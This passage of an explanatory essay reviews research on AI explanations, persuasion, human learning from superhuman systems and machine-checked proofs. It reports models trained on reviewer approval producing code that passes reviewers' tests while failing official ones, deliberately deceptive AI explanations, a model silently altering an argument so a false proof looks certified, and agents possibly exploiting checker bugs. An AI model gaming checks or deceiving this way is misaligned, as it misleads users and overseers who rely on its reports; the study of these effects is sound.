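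On programming tasks, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests reviewers thought of. One of its programs passed every test the reviewer wrote but 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

The models were small, with seven billion weights each, and reviewers with more time might have caught more errors. The programming reward also only approximated human approval. Wen and colleagues chose it after noticing that reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests. But nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the problem seems to come from rewarding what reviewers approve of. Developers can also train models to write solutions that people find easier to check.

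### Explanations written to deceive

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied explanations meant to mislead. They asked 589 people to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline true or false, and people could revise their ratings. About half the labels were wrong. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw a reason, which the language model GPT-3 had written by completing a sentence such as "This is FALSE because".

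In an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation had a smaller but still considerable effect, raising belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by another 0.72.

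Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison. The difference may arise because honest explanations often support what readers already believe, so readers have less reason to change their ratings. It is safer to conclude that people failed to resist deceptive explanations than that deception is inherently more convincing.

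People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's subject were more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. People were less likely to believe a false headline if the stated reason would not have supported it even if the reason were true. But to reject a valid argument from a false premise, a reader has to know or look up the facts.

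The 2024 version of the paper also covered trivia questions, and one of its examples labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true. The explanation it labels deceptive is that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange. The error doesn't affect the results for the news headlines, but it suggests that even researchers who study false explanations can mistake a true one for false.

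### More claims than anyone can check

A system that can converse with its reader has more chances to persuade her, because it can answer each of her doubts. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). They report that 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's agreement with British policy proposals by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, on a 100-point scale. The AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

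The debaters had helped choose the topics, been paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Many later returned for eight hours of coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead after the coaching. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children.

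The AI's advantage apparently came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

Most policy questions have no agreed right answer, so these experiments don't show that people accepted errors. Hearing more relevant facts may also have given people good reason to change their minds. But if the sheer amount of information persuades people, requiring AI systems to explain more could make them more convincing without making them easier to check. Six AI replies of average length would total nearly 1,800 words. People can read that much in a few minutes, but they could not look up every claim in that time.

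Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who already knew more about an issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). Knowledge seems to give some protection, but the people who most need an explanation usually lack that knowledge.

### The feeling of understanding

People may not be able to tell reliably which answers are right, and psychologists have found that their feeling of having understood an explanation is unreliable too.

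In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, and typically stayed lower after participants tried to answer a question that tested their understanding. Most found that they knew what a lock did and what its parts looked like, but not how the parts worked together. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate of one's understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for the plots of films.

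People can usually tell whether they know a capital city, because they either recall a name or don't. A mechanism has many levels of detail, and someone who can picture the top level may assume that she could explain the rest. She rarely has to, so she rarely finds out whether she can. When the device is in front of her, she may also think she already knows details that she is only seeing.

Rozenblit and Keil tested what people thought they already knew, not what they gained from reading an AI's explanation, but people reading one would probably make a similar mistake. A clear paragraph about a mole's edge and colour gives a high-level explanation, and a dermatologist who follows each sentence may feel that she could have reached the diagnosis herself. Like Ryle's pupil, she could accept every statement and still be unable to draw the inference.

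People are also poor judges of how much AI explanations help them. On the logic questions in Bansal's study, 63% of people found the AI's assistance useful when it came with written arguments adapted to its confidence, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants learned how little they understood only when they had to produce an explanation themselves. A hospital could test a dermatologist's understanding the same way, by hiding the network's explanation and asking her which change in the mole would have altered the diagnosis. To find out whether the explanations help her catch errors, the hospital could include cases that the network got wrong and count how many she rejects. It would learn very little about her understanding or her ability to catch errors by asking her how clear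 the explanations were.

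## Can people learn from a system that knows more than they do?

People have become better at chess, Go and simple puzzles by learning from machines that outperform them. They learned mostly by studying what the machines did rather than reading explanations of it. But people who let a machine do the work often learn less than people who do it themselves, and experienced doctors may even lose skill.

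A test of knowledge transfer, on new cases and without the system, also needs a comparison group. Suppose some trainees diagnose 60 moles in 100 correctly, spend a month studying a network's verdicts, and then diagnose 72 new moles in 100 correctly without it. Part of that gain may come from a month of looking at moles. If a similar group spent the month practising without the network and improved from 60 to 67, the network contributed

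$$(72-60)-(67-60) = 5 \text{ points}.$$

The best-known study of people learning from a superhuman system measured the first bracket but not the second.

### Looking for chess ideas that have no name

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that it still developed many concepts that chess players would recognise. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that players would not recognise and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

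AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it considers worse. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of numbers $v$, one for each activation in a layer of the network. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. If the concept is the reason for a plan, its score should be higher along the preferred line than along a worse one. A computer therefore solves

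$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t \le T.$$

Here $z_t^+$ is the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, $z_t^-$ is the activations after $t$ moves of the worse line, and $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$. Setting $v$ to all zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the scores must differ by some margin. Keeping the sum small makes most of the numbers in $v$ zero, so the concept depends on relatively few activations. The problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution rather than one that is only better than its neighbours.

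In a toy layer with three activations, the preferred line might give (2, 5, 1) and the worse line (2, 3, 4). With the list (0, 1, 0), their scores are 5 and 3, so the second activation could represent the concept. The layers the researchers searched have thousands of activations, and many lists can fit one position by accident, so they also compared the preferred line with worse lines that branched off later. For plans that aim to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

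The method produces many concepts that are already familiar or that apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, which means it would score about 61% against the weaker one. A concept that explains such a disagreement is probably one that AlphaZero learned late.

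They then tested whether another AI could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. The same student improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

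Finally, the researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. It is a reasonable test of novelty, but it covers only what grandmasters have played, and they may know ideas they seldom get to use.

The surviving concepts became chess puzzles. In one, a grandmaster chose to put White's bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The purpose of the detour becomes clear a few moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works because the advanced pawn has left Black's king exposed. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be lost. Chess players have long known how to provoke a weakness,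 but the grandmasters had not seen the idea used like this.

### What the four grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
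| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before being taught the concepts and 47% after. Nobody described or named the concepts for them. The researchers taught by example partly to avoid the errors a written explanation could introduce, and their method doesn't produce written descriptions anyway. When the researchers tried to describe one concept, they admitted that it may not be clear what its puzzles have in common. The grandmasters seem to have learned much as the trainee does when he works beside the dermatologist and picks up what she can't tell him.

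The evidence that they learned these particular concepts is fairly weak. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this average and this mix of rises and falls must have a standard error of at least about 0.3. The improvement could still be real, but it is less certain than it would be if the standard error were 0.12.

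The study also had no second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, although it did include such a comparison for the AI student. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players who constantly search for unobvious ideas. They call the study a proof of concept.

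The participants ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players, and all had held world championship titles. They could probably see what mattered in AlphaZero's solutions because they already knew so much chess. The researchers expect that other people might need to be taught differently.

Better systems may also be harder to learn from. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers that account for its stronger play.

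### Copying and understanding in Go

Go offers a much larger body of evidence. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and players could soon study with similar programs at home. These programs typically show a recommended move, its likely continuations and the chance of winning, but give no reasons. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used one of them, KataGo, to assess 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the study compared the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the best move available.

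The quality of human play had hardly changed in 66 years, but it improved substantially after 2016. Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. The researchers identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Before 2016, these new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than familiar ones on an index of move quality. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points, even though familiar moves had also improved by 0.60 points.

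Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved just by memorising the programs' moves. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves improved as well. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence without precedent, but the moves after that also improved. So did players' replies when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not have helped.

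These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences. They are less convincing about corner patterns, because a player can reuse one even when the whole-board position is new. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice might also still be its second choice, or another program's first. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points to a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match such a program's, which suggests that people have copied a good deal. Still, a player who has memorised a corner pattern has to recognise when it fits the rest of the board, whereas Ryle's chess pupil could not tell when his maxims applied.

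*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that comes closer to proving that the programs caused the improvement than the timing alone does. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This supplies something like the second bracket in the calculation above. The same source reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

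Even so, the players did not catch up. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while one version of AlphaGo reached 5,185. Taken literally, the difference means the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600.

### A strategy that survived without the machines

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the comparison group that the chess study lacked. Its 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network of nodes, and each move gained or lost them points. Participants who avoided losses could collect up to 200 points per move, or 2,000 in total, while those who accepted three early losses of 50 points each could reach moves worth 400 and score up to 2,650.

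In 15 human-only groups, only one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. A small neural network discovered it in about five minutes by practising on 1,000 training networks.

In another 15 groups, three of the eight players in the first of five generations were machines, and all later players were people. Each person in the next generation chose a player to learn from based on average scores, watched replays of that player's moves on four networks, copied them, and tried the same networks alone. They then solved new networks, and the following generation could watch their moves. In nine of the 15 groups, some people used the strategy in every later generation. In the last generation, people in the groups that had started with machines still earned about 229 points more on average than people in the human-only groups.

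Nobody received an explanation of the strategy. But when the researchers asked people to write down their approach, about 30% to 50% in each generation mentioned deliberately accepting losses. So examples can lead to explicit knowledge, at least when the idea fits into one sentence.

Brinkmann and colleagues had to search for a suitable task. In pilot experiments, people found the simple strategies without help, and could not learn or pass on those that needed long, exact sequences of moves. Their result therefore shows that people can learn something from a machine that they would almost never have found themselves, but it is little evidence of how many machine discoveries are like that. Even the strategy that people did learn died out in six of the 15 groups.

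### Rules that help and rules that get in the way

Written rules can teach people concepts that they fail to learn from examples. Donald Michie's criterion requires a program to teach people to perform better. In 2018, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues tested this criterion with a program that learns logical rules. The concept was a relation built from other relations, just as a grandparent is a parent of a parent. People could not work it out from examples but could apply the program's definition correctly once they had it, so the program met the criterion.

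In 2021, Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues found that a machine's rules can also harm human learning. They taught people a simple two-player game that was essentially noughts and crosses in a different form. Some learners received rules that a program had generated for choosing good moves, while others practised alone. Some rules helped, but others left learners significantly worse at the game than those who had no help.

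The researchers explained this with two limits. The rule must be simple enough for a person to take in, and applying it must take less mental effort than working out the answer without it. Even a correct and faithful rule can exceed either limit. A medical student who tries to follow a 40-step rule for diagnosing moles may lose her place at step 12, and following the rule leaves her less time to look at moles.

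Learning also depends on how much work an explanation leaves for the reader. In 2022, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina reported three experiments in which people made decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. People who saw a recommendation and an explanation before deciding made better decisions but showed no measurable learning. The same happened when people made their own choice first and then saw the recommendation and explanation. When people saw only the explanation and had to reach the answer themselves, they made better decisions and also learned.

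People presumably pay more attention to an explanation when they need it to find the answer. If so, a network designed only to train dermatologists would show a dermatologist "the edge is ragged and the spot has grown since March" and leave the diagnosis to her. This would suit a busy clinic poorly, because the patient needs the most accurate diagnosis available today. A hospital could reserve the method for training cases with known answers.

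Researchers could coin a new word for a concept that existing words don't fit. Schut and colleagues suggest that a really new chess concept may need its own word, since any description in ordinary language will make it sound like something players already know. Kim and colleagues call the new concept in their chess-tutor example "super_chess_37". They mention an existing technique that gives a language model a new word for one of its own concepts, such as the model's standard for a good answer rather than a person's.

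In 2025, John Hewitt and colleagues tested a technique called neologism learning. They added a word to a model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word, using texts that illustrated a concept such as flattery or a wrong answer. They then asked the model to define the word and gave the definition back to see whether it produced the same behaviour. It often did. But some definitions worked even though they relied on words that seem unrelated to the concept to a human reader, so a definition could pass this test without teaching a person anything.

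These experiments tested only models, so they don't show whether people can learn anything from the new words. A name would at least let players discuss a concept and look up more examples of it, but they would still have to study the puzzles to learn what a name like "super_chess_37" means.

### When the system does the practising

Most people who use AI at work are trying to finish a task rather than learn. In *How AI impacts skill formation*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how this affects learning. They asked 52 software developers, mostly junior, to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant during the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without it.

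The developers who had the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. They finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance. The gap in scores was largest for questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need if they are to check what AI systems write.

Developers who asked for explanations did better on the quiz than those who asked only for code. Seven people used the assistant mainly for questions about how the library worked and wrote the code themselves. They averaged at least 65%, as did small groups who asked for explanations together with the code or afterwards. Those who handed over the coding, or had the assistant fix their errors, averaged less than 40%. This gives some support to the idea that explanations pass on knowledge, but the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked about concepts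 may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't test what they would remember a month later.

A larger experiment, reported by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in 2025, did control what the assistant offered. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without an AI system based on GPT-4. Compared with students who practised without AI, those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. Another version gave teacher-prepared hints and avoided giving away the answers. Its users did 127% better in practice but showed no clear gain in the exam, where they did about as well as the students who had practised without AI.

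These results make it risky to use the work people produce with AI to judge what they have learned. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one uses it to practise more and the other to avoid practising. The study followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and compared their records on a website that can't enforce a ban on AI with their entry to supervised contests that can. The patterns fit the idea that programmers who add AI to their practice get into the contests, while those who replace practice with it don't. Yao did not assign anyone to either kind of use, so other differences between the programmers could explain the patterns.

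Developers often report learning from AI. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, of whom 36.9% described doing work that had previously been beyond them. Some also wrote down standards and background knowledge that they had never had to state before, because AI agents needed the instructions. In Collins's terms, they were making relational tacit knowledge explicit. But a survey cannot show whether developers who do new work with an assistant could also do it alone.

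People who are already skilled face a different risk, since they may stop using their skills. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, or camera examinations of the bowel, at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. In these unaided examinations, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

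The doctors had thousands of marked growths to learn from, yet they seem to have become worse at finding growths without the marks. A mark appears whether or not the doctor has searched that part of the picture, so she can gradually stop searching. The grandmasters and the puzzle players, by contrast, always had to produce the next answer themselves. The study of the doctors was observational and short, and a change in the patients or a heavier workload could account for part of the decline. Doctors might also search less carefully on days without the system but recover quickly if it were removed permanently.

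Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 hints at what happens when help goes away. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The study found that less experienced developers in Italy worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. The novices had apparently been relying on a tool that made their work worse, and they still had their own skills. But they had used ChatGPT for only a few months, and some trainees starting now will never have practised without such a system.

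## Can a result be verified when nobody understands it?

Mathematicians can now be sure that certain results are correct even though nobody understands why. In November 2026, computers confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before anyone could explain how the proof worked. Such verification needs an exactly stated claim and a program that can check every step of the argument for it, and few fields outside mathematics have either.

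### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that software would work as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from basic axioms by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a professor, a student or a language model suggested the steps.

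Here is a complete theorem in two lines:

```
theorem zero_minus (n : ℕ) : 0 - n = 0 :=
  Nat.zero_sub n
```

The first line states that 0 − n = 0 for every natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on). The second line proves it by citing a fact in Lean's library, and the kernel accepts the proof. The theorem is true because the natural numbers include no negatives, and Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero. Anyone who reads the first line as ordinary arithmetic, where 0 − 5 is −5, will think Lean is broken.

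The kernel has no information about what anyone meant to prove, so it could not warn someone who wanted a theorem about ordinary subtraction that she had proved something else. She has to read the statement on the first line herself and know what each symbol stands for. She can skip the proof on the second line, which saves a great deal of work when a proof is millions of lines long and its statement is still short.

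Automated systems have already exploited this gap, though probably not on purpose. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes an attempt to have a system translate an AI's disproof of a Paul Erdős conjecture into Lean. Lean's library lacked some of the number theory the argument needed, so the system used placeholder structures that passed the checks but proved nothing. Another team completed a translation, but had to list two of the deepest results in the argument as unproved assumptions.

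Even so, a kernel is much harder to fool than a human reviewer. Terence Tao told Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, so readers knew to be careful, but "AI has broken that signal". Fluent writing doesn't affect whether a kernel accepts a proof. Wen's team found that a model could earn approval by making wrong answers look right, but a model whose proofs are checked by a kernel can succeed only by producing a valid proof or exploiting a bug.

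Proof checkers do have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding them that year, which led to a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner has seen no agent try this unless told to. The usual precaution is to run several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

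### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots,$$

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) for which the sum itself makes no sense. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for counting them is off by at most about 1.1 million.

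On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. He posted a four-page note and a proof in Lean, but no ordinary paper. The Lean proof has 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files, according to *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante.

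The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared their "full confidence" in the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for this:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people reported this independently.
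3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two separate tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, including con-leche, accepted it.

Humans can check the statement, on which everything else depends. In words, it is "if zeta is zero at $s$, and $s$ is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2". It excludes 1 because zeta has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published the formal statement the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof. They also used their definitions to prove a well-known theorem about prime numbers, a proof that would probably have failed if they had defined zeta wrongly.

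Individual mathematicians ran their own checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a second, independently written kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend and found no errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the same kernel checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Ordinary programs that follow fixed rules produced the verdicts, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks without Claude. This matters because Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, and Claude had helped to find the proof. The proof could now be wrong only if several unrelated checkers had all missed the same error.

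### Seventeen million lines and no explanation

None of these checks required anyone to follow the argument. On 2 December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, believed no human yet fully understood the proof. Even Alpöge, who had steered the project towards a promising approach, had not mastered the mathematics Claude then used.

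Many people heard that a written version would run to 250,000 pages. Business Standard reported that Alpöge later apologised and said he had meant this as a joke. He also admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and expected much of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

He was soon proved right about that. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two much shorter versions. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that these have also passed independent checks. The table shows what a mathematician could read by the end of the month.

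| Text | Length | Confirmed by proof checkers? |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's original code | 17.4 million lines | Yes |
| Shortened code, edition for readers | About 300,000 lines | Yes |
| Shortened code, compact edition | About 76,000 lines | Yes |
| Rubinstein's guide in ordinary mathematical prose | 265 pages | No |
| Masullo's separate proof | 940 pages | No |

At ten seconds a line, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to read the original and a little over five weeks to read the compact edition. But people can read code without understanding it, and shorter code is usually denser. Rubinstein tries to supply the explanation in his guide, which he wrote with Claude and two other AI systems. He derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 further claims, none of which the guide fully proves. Readers still have to trust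 the Lean code for those claims.

Mathematicians are almost certain that Alpöge's proof is correct, although nobody can explain it. The last entry in the table has the opposite problem. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, spent almost 12 years on a proof without using AI and released an unfinished draft on the same day as Alpöge. At least one person can explain his argument, but nobody can yet be sure that it is correct. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, examined the draft for months and considers it credible, but many specialists are waiting to judge it because an earlier attempt by Masullo failed.

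Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. His criticism seems harsh, given that Alpöge said openly what he did not know and published everything needed to check the result. But Alpöge did leave other people to explain the proof.

### When the paper and the code contain different proofs

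A company might avoid this criticism by publishing a readable paper alongside the Lean code, as OpenAI did in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", meaning its speed would become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that it could, after thousands of AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours.

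Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the code and found that the two contain different proofs. One of the paper's lemmas (intermediate results) bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function, which measure how fast it changes, how fast that rate changes, and so on. According to the paper, this requires control of $m+4$ derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code requires $m+5$, so the kernel had checked only a weaker lemma. In another case, concerning pressure in the fluid, the code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument.

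Bastounis and colleagues use a school-level example to show how this can happen. Suppose someone wants to prove that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when $x \ge -1$. She factorises it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and claims that both factors are non-negative. This is wrong, as $x = 0$ shows, because $p(0)$ is 1 while her product is −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof. It silently used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid proof. The user now has a false argument and a certificate that appears to confirm it.

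Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The paper's lemma is stronger than the Lean version by one derivative, but this does not affect the theorem, because the Lean proof works with the weaker lemma. However, Lean has not checked the stronger lemma, so a mathematician who wants to reuse it has to verify it herself.

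This is the problem of faithful explanation again, in the field where it should be easiest to avoid. A model could produce a correct result, a certificate for it, and a convincing text that did not describe what the computer had certified. The mismatch was not hard to find once someone suspected it. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which lemma worried them, it found the mismatch in less than four minutes.

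Comparing a text with its formal version is much harder in general. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. Their theorem covers all possible texts, so it does not rule out checking a particular paper, as they did.

### Badly written or too hard?

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said people might be unable to understand a proof either because it is badly explained or because it is too complicated for anyone to read in a lifetime. He was answering a hypothetical question about an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in interviews recorded before Alpöge's announcement and summarised in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*. Litt expected many mathematicians to work on a badly explained proof, with help from AI. He thought a proof too complicated to read would make people more confident in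 something they already believed, but would hardly change their working lives.

One recent proof was clearly hard to follow because it was badly explained. In October 2026, OpenAI published a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University reportedly condensed the argument to half a page. He had called OpenAI's papers on the subject "horribly written" and thought any journal would reject them. His version presumably relies on results that specialists already know, so a beginner would still need much more explanation. But the length of the original paper was evidently a poor guide to the difficulty of the idea.

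The full Riemann proof also seems to have been at least partly padding, because Sernau's team cut it to less than 1/200 of its original length in five days. Some of the difficulty may remain even if the proof is written well. Tao thinks it appears to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures that connects distant parts of mathematics, and another mathematician remarked that it seems to contain nearly all the number theory of the last 50 years. That would make it very hard to learn, but not foreign to human mathematics. Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, regards it as largely a victory for human mathematics because it builds on structures that people created, according to a Financial Times article summarised by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

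The proof of the four-colour theorem is a better candidate for one that is too complicated to read. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians proved it in 1976 by reducing it to thousands of cases and having a computer check each one. Later proofs are simpler but still need a computer, and Tao observes that nobody has found a conceptually clear one. But people understand the strategy, and the failure to find a short proof in half a century doesn't show that none exists.

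Formal proofs can help people understand an argument. The mathematician Peter Scholze still had doubts about one of his own theorems, so a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". If a team removes a step and the kernel still accepts the proof, the step was unnecessary. But the team could ask Scholze why his steps were there, and nobody can yet explain all of Alpöge's steps.

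### What is a proof for?

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the American mathematician William Thurston recalled that as a young man he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Other mathematicians began to leave the subject because they had heard he was finishing it off. Thurston came to think that they had wanted understanding more than answers, and that his papers had not given them enough of it. The papers assumed background knowledge that was mostly in the heads of a few specialists. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people how he thought about them, and the field grew.

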